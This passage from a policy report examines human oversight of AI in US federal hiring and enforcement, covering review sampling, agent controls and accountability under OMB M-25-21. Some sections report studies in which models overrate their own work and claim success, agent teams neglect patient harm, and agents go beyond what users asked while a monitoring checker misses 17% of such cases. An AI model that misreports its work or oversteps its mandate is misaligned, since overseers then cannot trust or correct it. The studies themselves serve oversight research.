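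The economists used these results to design several policies and tested them on new participants, who judged 40 statements each.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three broad signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its probability | 74.7% |
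| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its probability | 74.9% |

The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of these results. Dividing the cases well mattered much more than helping people with the cases they received, since showing them the probability on those cases added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. The participants were mainly too confident in what they had found out themselves. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

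The economists then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. The best mix of Sol's and people's decisions would be right 86.7% of the time, with people deciding 13.9% of cases. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, but they cast serious doubt on the idea that having a person in the loop on every case makes results more accurate.

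The study does not settle the question for hiring. Its participants were laypeople judging neutral facts, and mistakes in either direction counted equally. In earlier research by two of the same economists, professional radiologists had the opposite problem, distrusting the AI more than they overrated themselves. Personnel specialists would have their own V, and there seems to be no published estimate of it. An agency that automated its confident cases could also no longer rely on OPM's position, which depends on an official considering every application. It would have to apply the seven minimum practices, which may be worthwhile if its measurements show that applicants get more accurate results.

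### A second reader for disputes

If the reviewer overrides the software or the applicant contests the result, the agency gives the file to another person, whose decision stands. To choose that person, the agency could use the rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which picks the available expert most likely to be right, as long as that expert is more likely to be right than the software.

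Having a second person reread the outputs that reviewers overturn has limited benefit. If reviewers of the ranked files wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs they see, they would overturn 3,360 outputs rightly and 352 wrongly. Rereading all 3,712 would take about 742 hours. A second reader who is right nine times in ten would restore 317 of the wrongly changed outputs but undo 336 good corrections. Because most overrides are right, the second reader has to be right more than about 90.5% of the time to fix more errors than they introduce. The 1,440 errors that the original reviewer missed would not get a second reading, because the reviewer and the software agree on those outputs.

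Second readings make more sense for overrides that would newly reject an applicant and for disputes that applicants raise. The second reader should decide before seeing the earlier answers, because the Greek teachers stayed close to whatever score they saw first. Responsibility must also be clear. Gaube and colleagues treat expert review of borderline cases as one of several oversight roles that an organization must explicitly assign.

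### Software that checks software

An ordinary program can check all 200,000 outputs at little cost. It can confirm that a quoted line appears in the résumé, that the cited document belongs to the right applicant, or that the dates add up to a year. But it cannot determine whether work under another job title counts as specialized experience. An agency might use a second AI for that, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

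Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had AI systems grade about 5,000 items, such as essay criteria and chatbot replies, that people had already graded. Two of the systems were cheap models that return only probabilities. On the most confident errors of one of these, Jev, language models from three developers gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other cheap model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models made the same errors too. Passing uncertain cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single system, even when the researchers chose the cutoffs with hindsight.

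Buying a better model to check outputs may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate and when they share a developer or base architecture.

Models can also be biased when they check their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own operations, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades them by the standard it applies to staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task and that models preferred their own output to better human work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", found that agents trying to invent a training method achieved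 at most 15% of the gain from one that people had designed. Checking a résumé against a stated requirement is a narrower task, so self-preference may matter less there, but an agency should not count a model's approval of its own answer as a review.

There is also evidence that AI checkers can be useful, especially when they learn from experts. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings of AI-generated research ideas from 6,749 scientists. Standard AI evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat leading models by up to 27% and closed the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers. An agency with a good archive of specialists' decisions might train a checker this way, but it would also learn any mistakes the specialists shared. Rao and Callison-Burch's results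 are also encouraging in one respect. On most of the graded scales, the cheap models' confidence was a useful guide to their errors, which an agency needs in order to choose which files people check.

A second AI can help people find errors faster even if it repeats most of the original system's mistakes. Suppose the second AI is also wrong on 4% of the hypothetical agency's files and repeats 90% of the original system's errors. The two disagree on 1,600 files, and the original system is wrong on half of them. Reviewing those files takes 320 hours and corrects 560 errors, or one every 34 minutes, compared with one every 2.4 hours under the risk ranking. But the original system is still wrong on 3.6% of the files where the two agree, only slightly below its overall rate of 4%. The agency should therefore have people review the disagreements and keep sampling the agreements. A checker from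 another developer that is given the résumé and the requirement, but not the original answer, would probably repeat fewer of the original system's errors.

### Who gets a human reader

Under selective review, a person reads only some applicants' files. This is not unfair in itself, since hurriedly reading every file could give more people a wrong result. But a ranking that works well on average can still work poorly for a particular group.

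Suppose 20,000 of the 200,000 applicants have military careers, and the software is wrong about 8.5% of them and 3.5% of everyone else. The ranking still puts 60% of all errors into the reviewed files, but this includes only 23% of the errors about military applicants, compared with 70% of the errors about everyone else.

| Applicants left with a wrong result | Random review | Ranked review |
|---|---|---|
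| Military careers | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Everyone else | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| All | 3.4% | 2.3% |

Both groups get fewer wrong results under the ranking, which is a reasonable argument for using it. But military applicants go from 2.4 times as likely as others to get a wrong result to four times as likely. The agency could read all 20,000 of their files. This would use half its reviews and lower their error rate to just over 2.5%, but leave more errors in everyone else's results. How many additional errors to accept is a policy choice, and the people who set the cutoff should make it deliberately.

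Shah and colleagues recommend checking which groups a ranking removes from human review. To do this, the agency has to use the random draw to compare the errors that remain across groups. Counting reviews is not enough, because the agency could read a fifth of the files in each group and still produce the results above.

Among individual applicants, those facing rejection have the strongest claim to have a person read their file. It would be fairest for a person to read every file before a rejection becomes final, with the ranking deciding only the order and which files get extra time. An agency that cannot do this should at least tell applicants when no person has read their file and have someone read it on request. Relying on requests alone would not be enough, though, because the hypothetical applicant with the overlooked year of experience might believe the letter that says she does not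 qualify and not ask.

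## Overseeing AI agents that take actions

An agency can choose which outputs to check only if the system holds them for review. An AI agent carries out a series of actions in other systems, such as looking up a record, sending a letter and updating a case file, and it may not pause for review. The recipient may then get the letter before anyone at the agency has read it.

An agent also takes many small steps, each building on earlier ones. If it builds on a mistake, every later step can still look correct. If a case takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of cases contain at least one mistake. At 99.9%, about 2% do. These figures assume mistakes are independent and the agent never repairs one, so they may overstate the problem.

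### One request to a motor carrier

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, part of the Transportation Department, oversees companies that run trucks and buses. It handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape inspection, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. The department is considering AI agents for low-risk parts of this work, such as requesting documents from a carrier. The following hypothetical example shows roughly how an investigator would use such an agent.

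| Step | What might go wrong | What a person could do | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigator asks for proof of insurance from a list of carriers | The instruction is vague | Set limits on the task | Yes |
| The agent finds each carrier's record | It picks a company with a similar name | Approve the matches or check a sample | Yes |
| It drafts a request | It sets the wrong deadline | Approve the draft | Yes |
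| It sends the request | The letter goes to the wrong company | Approve the letter before it goes | No, but they can send a correction |
| It waits and sends reminders | It treats a late reply as a refusal | Watch the overdue list and pause reminders | Partly |
| It compares the reply with the record | It misreads a date | Check the mismatches | Yes, while the case is open |
| It closes the case or refers it to an investigator | It closes a case that needed a closer look | Approve closures or reread a sample | Yes, by reopening the case |

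Suppose the agent picks the wrong company in the second step. That company has never heard of the truck and ignores the letter. The agent sends two reminders, then reports that the carrier failed to respond. An investigator who reads only the final report sees a complete file with dates and copies of three letters. Before the first letter went out, she could have caught the mistake in seconds by comparing the company's registration number with the one on her list.

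Approving every action would take a lot of staff time. If the agent handled 500,000 cases a year, with 20 actions per case, and staff spent 30 seconds approving each action, they would need about 83,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of 48 people. If they instead spent two minutes on each case, just before the first letter goes out, the work would take nine or ten people.

### What the controls prevent

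Narrow permissions limit what the agent can reach. If its account can only read carrier records and send one type of letter, it cannot suspend a carrier's right to operate, even if it misreads a case. But it could still send a letter to the wrong company. Existing access systems also fit agents poorly. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a white paper from a working group on federal identity management, points out that these systems are designed for users who work at human speed and have fairly fixed permissions, while agents work much faster and can start other agents.

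Spending and volume limits cap the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed. If an agent sends 300 letters an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for two eight-hour days affects 4,800 carriers. A limit of 200 letters a day would reduce that to 400, but it would allow only about 50,000 letters a year, a tenth of the number of inspections. An agency could start with a low limit and raise it as samples of the agent's work show no errors.

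Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's irreversible steps gives her a chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect. This works only if she reads what she approves, and it does not prevent harm that builds up from reversible steps, such as an agent wrongly marking hundreds of cases as low priority.

Staff need a log to tell which carriers received a wrong letter, although a log does not prevent errors by itself. It should record each letter the agent sent, which company the agent chose, and the evidence it used to choose.

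A stop mechanism halts further actions but does not undo earlier ones, and it can also cause harm. If staff switch off the agent while 3,000 carriers are preparing replies, the deadlines keep running and nobody reads what they send. The stop mechanism should therefore freeze deadlines and pass open cases to a person.

Someone also has to decide when to use it. Naming an owner keeps the program office and the IT staff from each assuming that the other is watching the agent. The owner still needs time to watch it and the knowledge to recognize a bad case.

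### Officials disagree about who must approve

Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a person in the loop "untenable", set conditions for letting agents run alone. Will reports that he wants a strong risk management framework, an analysis of the agency's networks and a buffer zone within them, which he said his department has. Rojas is a security lead, and his conditions mostly protect systems. They could keep an agent out of the payroll database but wouldn't stop it from contacting the wrong company.

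Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who favors keeping people in the loop, was also thinking about security. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said "you are still responsible for the consequences".

At another conference in 2026, Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several Transportation Department units, said the most ambitious uses of AI would require taking people out of the loop. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said, according to FedScoop. But he proposed handing over only "benign decisions", and he acknowledged that the government has to be able to explain its decisions. Melody Bell of the Energy Department said her organization would always keep people involved. Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said its work was too complex for AI to replace humans, though that remark was about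 staffing rather than whether someone approves each step.

All five were speaking for themselves at public events, and none of their agencies seems to have turned these views into written policy.

Saini's best argument is that for carriers nobody inspects now, the alternative to an agent that makes some mistakes may be no check at all. This is a good reason to use agents, but a weaker one for skipping approval of the letter, since approving it would take about a fifth of the staff needed to approve every action. It is also hard to say which decisions are benign. A request for documents is harmless if the carrier can ignore it without consequence, but if silence counts against the carrier, a letter sent to the wrong address can do real damage. An agency therefore has to judge each step by how later steps use its result.

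### How people supervise agents in practice

There seem to be no published figures on how federal employees supervise agents. The best available data come from the AI developer Anthropic and mostly concern programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, accept 93% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone does not show that this is happening, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

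Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's interpretation amounts to a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight.

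That is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may give the agent harder work that needs more correction. An interruption is also not necessarily a caught error. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also run tests and restore earlier versions of their files, while an investigator cannot take back a letter after sending it.

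Of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any review that customers carried out elsewhere. The data end in early 2026, so they may understate how much freedom people now give agents. The 0.8% figure is a poor guide for agencies because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. By that standard, an agent that sends a letter once in every 20 actions would have a rate of at least 5%.

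If people do approve by habit, an agency could ask them to approve fewer actions and let software handle the rest. Claude Code's auto mode does this. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project. A second model checks most other actions against what the user asked for. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot affect its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

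In tests, this checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the checker usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one incident that shaped the design, and that resembles the mistaken carrier, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the checker where the stakes are high.

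### When several agents share the work

An agency might split the motor carrier case among agents, with one finding records, another writing letters and a third reading replies. Each could do its part well without any of them confirming that the letter went to the right company.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that agents trained to behave well individually can behave worse as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why. In its main experiment, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to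 do both, so the agents had to choose. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With three of the models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. With the other two, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it had the smallest, at 3 points. An agency therefore cannot rely on tests of a single agent, or of a team on some other task, to predict how its own team will behave.

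The researchers had another model read the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker on the news task, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

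| Change to the sepsis team | Average gain in the share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| A safety lead and a written specification | 32 points |

For comparison, a single agent did 24 points better than the ordinary team. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work or refer safety concerns to the manager. Even the lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models.

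The lead in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results do not show that naming a federal employee as lead would have the same effect. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to have conflicting goals. But an agency that uses several agents could copy the arrangement with little effort by making one agent responsible for each carrier's case from start to finish, with the power to hold a letter. A person could then supervise that agent instead of following all of them.

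### Federal guidance and the fail-safe clause

No OMB memorandum on the White House list through late June 2026 has a title about AI agents. The General Services Administration does not seem to have published guidance on agents either, although its USAi platform gives agencies a chatbot and access to models for automated work. FedTech (2025) reported that agencies using the platform can apply their own guardrails or rely on the vendors' controls.

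The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST started an initiative on agent security, identity and compatibility in February 2026. The law firm Pillsbury describes a NIST concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get authorization. It also describes listening sessions that may inform later guidance.

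The most direct advice is joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued in May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarizes the advice as introducing agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks, and using strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that people should still approve high-impact actions. The guidance supports Rojas on privileges and monitoring, and Phogat where the consequences are serious, while allowing for Saini's benign decisions. But it is security advice and does not change what M-25-21 requires.

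M-25-21 covers agents because OMB's definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems. For high-impact uses, agencies must provide "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm" when practicable and consistent with existing practices. OMB does not define "fail-safe". A shutdown that freezes deadlines and hands over open cases would seem to qualify, but one that leaves thousands of replies unread is harder to defend because it may cause harm.

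OMB's footnote about automatic safety mechanisms gives little support for letting an agent send letters without approval, since a request for insurance papers can usually wait an hour. Even for emergency mechanisms, OMB says agencies must work out suitable oversight and accountability.

The test for high-impact AI also applies differently to agents. When an agent acts alone, no official independently justifies the action, so the AI output is almost certainly a principal basis for it. The classification then depends on whether the action has a significant effect. Asking a carrier for documents probably does not, but suspending the carrier would. In hiring, an agent that proposes interview times is probably not high-impact, while one that withdraws applicants who do not answer within three days affects their access to employment. Removing the official from the decision can therefore make a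 use subject to the seven minimum practices, including the fail-safe.

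## Who is accountable for an AI-assisted decision

Once an agency classifies a use of AI as high-impact, the office that wants the tool shares responsibility for it with a colleague who reviews the impact assessment, an official who signs to accept the risk, and the Chief AI Officer. If the tool then wrongly rejects an applicant, it matters which of them could have prevented that.

Under M-25-21, most of the responsibility for a particular hiring tool lies inside the agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI as of July 2025. No single agency has to meet all 94 requirements, because many are tasks for one office, such as GSA's duty to run an AI Center of Excellence. Some of the groups have little to do with individual decisions, such as the National Science and Technology Council,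 which coordinates research policy and advises the President.

### Who can stop a hiring tool

Suppose the hypothetical agency wants software to score applicants for analyst jobs. The agency would interview the ten highest scorers for each job, and nobody would read the other applications. The scores would then be a principal basis for deciding who gets considered, so the use would be high-impact.

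The human resources office tests the software and writes the impact assessment. A reviewer from elsewhere in the agency reads the assessment and notes that the software scores military careers too low. OMB requires the agency to keep her comments with the assessment and show them to the official who accepts the risk, who might be the head of human resources. He can send the software back for more work or sign. If he signs and the other practices are in place, the software can go live with the flaw the reviewer found without anyone having broken the procedure.

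| Who | Part in the process | What they can block under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Program office | Tests and runs the tool | Can decline to launch it or switch it off |
| Independent reviewer | Records concerns about the assessment | Can hold up the launch until the review is finished, but cannot refuse it |
| Official who accepts the risk | Reads the concerns and signs | Can refuse to sign, which leaves the assessment incomplete |
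| Chief AI Officer | Sets up the review process, tracks high-impact uses and decides on waivers | Can refuse or revoke a waiver, overturn a determination and act against a use that lacks the practices |
| AI governance board | Coordinates AI policy across offices | Has no stated veto over a single use |
| OMB | Receives reports and can ask for evidence | Has no stated power to approve or reject a single use |
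| Personnel specialist | Handles individual applications | Can correct one result if the agency lets her, but cannot stop the tool |

The board and OMB have more influence than the table suggests. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs the board at each large agency and can usually order a program office to stop, and OMB reviews agencies' budgets. But neither has to review a particular hiring tool before it goes live. M-25-21 requires the board to include people responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but it does not give them a veto.

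The Chief AI Officer has to promote AI as well as police it. OMB lets agencies give the job to an existing official with significant AI expertise, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Housing and Urban Development gave it to their chief information officers, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). A chief information officer knows the systems and has staff, advantages that someone in a newly created post might lack. But chief information officers may have to check the safeguards on tools they bought themselves.

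Some agencies have added their own steps. A Transportation Department committee advises the department's chief data and AI officer on whether a use of AI could significantly affect rights or safety, and reports its findings at board meetings. An Energy Department working group wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. These steps give more people a chance to object, although FedScoop does not describe either group as having a veto.

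### Accepting risk at the lowest appropriate level

OMB tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, reduce and accept the risks of AI. It does not define "appropriate", but it encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the results of the program that uses the tool.

Speed is one reason to delegate approval to the officials who run the programs. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026. A single senior official who spent two days on each assessment would need 180 working days, and would probably start signing without reading. A hiring director also knows things that a deputy secretary does not, such as which job titles the software handles badly and how much harm a late offer does. And if the tool fails, it is easier to ask one hiring director why she signed than to find out which members of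 a fifteen-person board reviewed the assessment carefully.

The same closeness makes the hiring director a poor judge of the risk. She has a target for filling jobs, and the tool helps her meet it. If the tool is wrong, the applicants bear most of the harm. The independent reviewer is supposed to correct for this, but OMB only requires that the reviewer work in the agency and have had no part in developing the tool. The reviewer could still report to the hiring director, and so may soften her concerns or leave some out.

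Letting lower-level officials approve AI tools can also produce different standards within one agency. One office might accept a tool that wrongly rejects 2% of applicants while another turns down the same tool for the same job. Each decision would look reasonable by itself, but an applicant's chances would depend on which office processed her file.

An agency can keep most of the speed and reduce the conflict of interest by having the hiring director sign when the reviewer has no serious concern, and the Chief AI Officer decide when the director and reviewer disagree. Senior officials would then read only the disputed assessments. M-25-21 is compatible with this arrangement, since it makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for setting up the independent review. The reviewer should come from outside the hiring director's chain of command, because someone who reports to the director may hold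 back objections.

M-25-21 does not require any official to sign for the remaining risks of an AI use that is determined not to be high-impact. If OPM's reasoning keeps a résumé tool out of the high-impact category, the only names left in the file are those of the specialists who decided the individual cases.

### Waivers

When an agency cannot meet one of the seven practices, its Chief AI Officer can waive it for a specific use on either of two grounds. The first is that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall. For instance, testing a hiring tool for bias against disabled applicants might mean collecting medical details that applicants would rather keep private. The second is that the requirement would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency hiring emergency staff after a hurricane might argue that it cannot wait for full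 testing.

The Chief AI Officer has to make the case in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting, and cannot delegate the decision. The later steps are:

1. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the agency reports its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB.
2. The agency publishes a summary with the reasons. If it has no active waivers, it says so.
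3. The Chief AI Officer reassesses the waiver if the use changes significantly, and certifies every year that it is still valid.

The second ground is loosely defined. OMB does not say whether a staff shortage counts as an impediment, and an agency that has lost a tenth of its workforce could call almost any safeguard an impediment. The reporting rules are the main protection against this.

Agencies have reported very few waivers. FedScoop found about 20 compliance plans in autumn 2025. All but three described a waiver process, but none confirmed that the agency had granted a waiver. In its April 2026 inquiry, FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Energy Department. It exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review. The inventory also listed the tool as not high-impact, and if that was correct, the tool needed no waiver.

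Several agencies were not meeting all seven practices at the April deadline, so the low number of waivers is not good news. A waiver creates a public record that an agency has skipped a safeguard, but an agency can list an unfinished safeguard as "in-progress" in the inventory without having to justify it.

Homeland Security has since given its Chief AI Officer a much broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a ban is not really a rule if one official can waive it. He objected that the privacy and civil rights offices do not review these waivers, that Congress and the public get no notice, and that the waivers do not expire.

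The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly certification and reports to OMB should still apply if the department waives one of the seven practices. Bowman's objections are stronger for rules that exist only in the directive. One of these bans improper large-scale monitoring of "individuals" and improper predictions of their emotional state or future behavior. Its wording could protect the department's own employees. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain anyone, because a competent Chief AI Officer could always write a justification.

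### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Shortly after the April 3, 2026 deadline for putting the seven practices in place, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported no active use out of compliance, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
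| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the independent review as not completed and the monitoring protocols as in progress |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use, but gave no risk levels in its inventory |
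| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs did the most work by this measure, and its four rollbacks suggest that the deadline changed what some offices did. But a completed field shows only that someone wrote an answer. Judging the quality of the testing or review would require examining it directly. NASA's spokesperson contradicted the agency's own inventory on this point.

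The agencies that missed the deadline had some excuse, because a 43-day shutdown had interrupted work in late 2025 and Homeland Security was more than 50 days into a partial shutdown in April. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology was not persuaded, noting that agencies had been working on similar practices for about two years, since the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024.

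Homeland Security posted its update in July, listing more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields. The department had also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", first deployed in 2019, which rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. An airport screening tool went live on June 11, after the deadline, with its appeal process marked "not applicable". Bowman thought that marking was wrong because the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept off a flight. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and ICE were still falling short of even the administration's minimal standards.

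The Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services do not seem to have published an update since April. Earlier in the year, none of the nine high-impact AI uses at the Justice Department's FBI had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the reviews needed to classify them, so nobody could say whether they needed the safeguards for high-impact AI. Because inspectors deliberately chose likely cases, the result can't be generalized to the department's other uses. The office agreed to require OMB's impact assessment template for every use by September 30,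 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

Rudolf Rojas, the department's IT program manager, has proposed letting AI tools run without a person in the loop once a strong risk management framework is in place. The same inspection reported that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had gone into service without an authorization to operate, the formal approval that a system's security risks are acceptable. Those figures come from the 2024 inventory and may have improved since. If they have not, the department has not met the main condition Rojas set for removing people from the loop.

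Some agencies reported no high-impact uses, including the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration (SBA). GAO found that the SBA published no inventories from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The seven uses it listed were in early development, so it is plausible that none were high-impact.

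OMB's response to the missed deadline is harder to find. FedScoop's two reports on the deadline mention no case in which OMB ordered an agency to switch off a tool, and OMB officials declined to meet with GAO for its 2025 study. An agency that missed the date could reasonably have expected few consequences beyond some bad press.

### Blame without control

When no senior official has to answer for a tool, the person who approved the individual result is the easiest one to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organization behind it.

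A personnel specialist at the hypothetical agency has 2.4 minutes for each application, so she gets through 150 in six hours each working day. The software gets 4% of them wrong, or six. If she catches one error in five, she corrects about one a day, and the other five go out with her name on them. She did not choose the software, cannot switch it off, and did not set the pace.

An investigator who opened one of the five files would see an applicant with a qualifying year of experience, a rejection and the specialist's approval. The approval would look careless, and the file would probably not show the 2.4 minutes.

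OPM's approach to hiring tools makes this more likely, because it relies on the official's review to justify each decision. If that review is shallow, the official is formally responsible for a judgment she never had time to make. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, favors clearer permission to use AI. That would protect an employee who adopts a tool from blame, but not one who has to approve its output all day.

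It is unclear how often federal agencies blame reviewers in this way. Reviewers are sometimes at fault. A specialist who has 12 minutes per file, no backlog and a clear instruction to read the résumé should answer for approving a file without doing so. If agencies excused reviewers entirely, front-line reviewers would have little reason to disagree with the software. But punishment may not improve reviews much, since a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the experiment with emissions tables.

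In *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* (FedScoop), Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. He wants agencies to decide before deployment who can suspend a tool and who accepts responsibility when it fails. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, covers public benefits such as Medicaid and food assistance. It likewise says that whoever oversees a system needs actual power to modify, suspend or end its use.

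In hiring, this means each person answers for what she controls. The specialist answers for how she used her time, and her supervisor for how much time she had. The official who accepted the risk answers for errors the agency knew about when he signed, and the program office for errors it would have found by sampling the results. Recording how many files each specialist handled per day would make this division workable, because an investigator could tell whether a bad approval came from one careless person or from an impossible quota.

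The specialist also needs some power over the tool. Without it, a specialist who discovers that the software ignores a certain job title can only correct the error one file at a time. An agency could let any reviewer who finds the same error three times in a week pause similar rejections, and require the program office to respond within a day. False alarms would delay some hiring, but one day is short compared with the 87 days that hiring takes on average.

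### How an applicant or employee contests a decision

The hypothetical applicant whose year of experience the software missed receives a letter saying she does not meet the minimum qualifications. The letter may not mention software, and none of M-25-21's seven practices requires the agency to tell her that it used AI in the decision. The Biden-era memorandum did require notice when a rights-impacting use led to an adverse decision about someone.

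If the tool is high-impact, OMB requires the agency to give the applicant access to a "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency may use an existing process for this. If the tool is not high-impact, the applicant depends on whatever reconsideration the agency already offers, which OPM tells agencies to preserve. In either case, the applicant probably could not sue to enforce OMB's M-25-21, because it governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public.

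If she asks for reconsideration, a second specialist can find the year of experience in her résumé and restore her to the list. This is the quickest remedy and the one that best fits her problem. It works only if she asks before the agency fills the job and the second specialist reads the résumé instead of the first decision.

If reconsideration fails, her other options are narrow. Rejected applicants generally cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears federal employees' appeals of serious discipline. The main exceptions depend on the kind of wrong:

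| Claim | Where it goes | Usual first deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, for example by race, sex, age or disability | A counselor in the agency's equal employment opportunity office, then a formal complaint | 45 days |
| Violation of veterans' preference | The Labor Department, then possibly the Board | 60 days |
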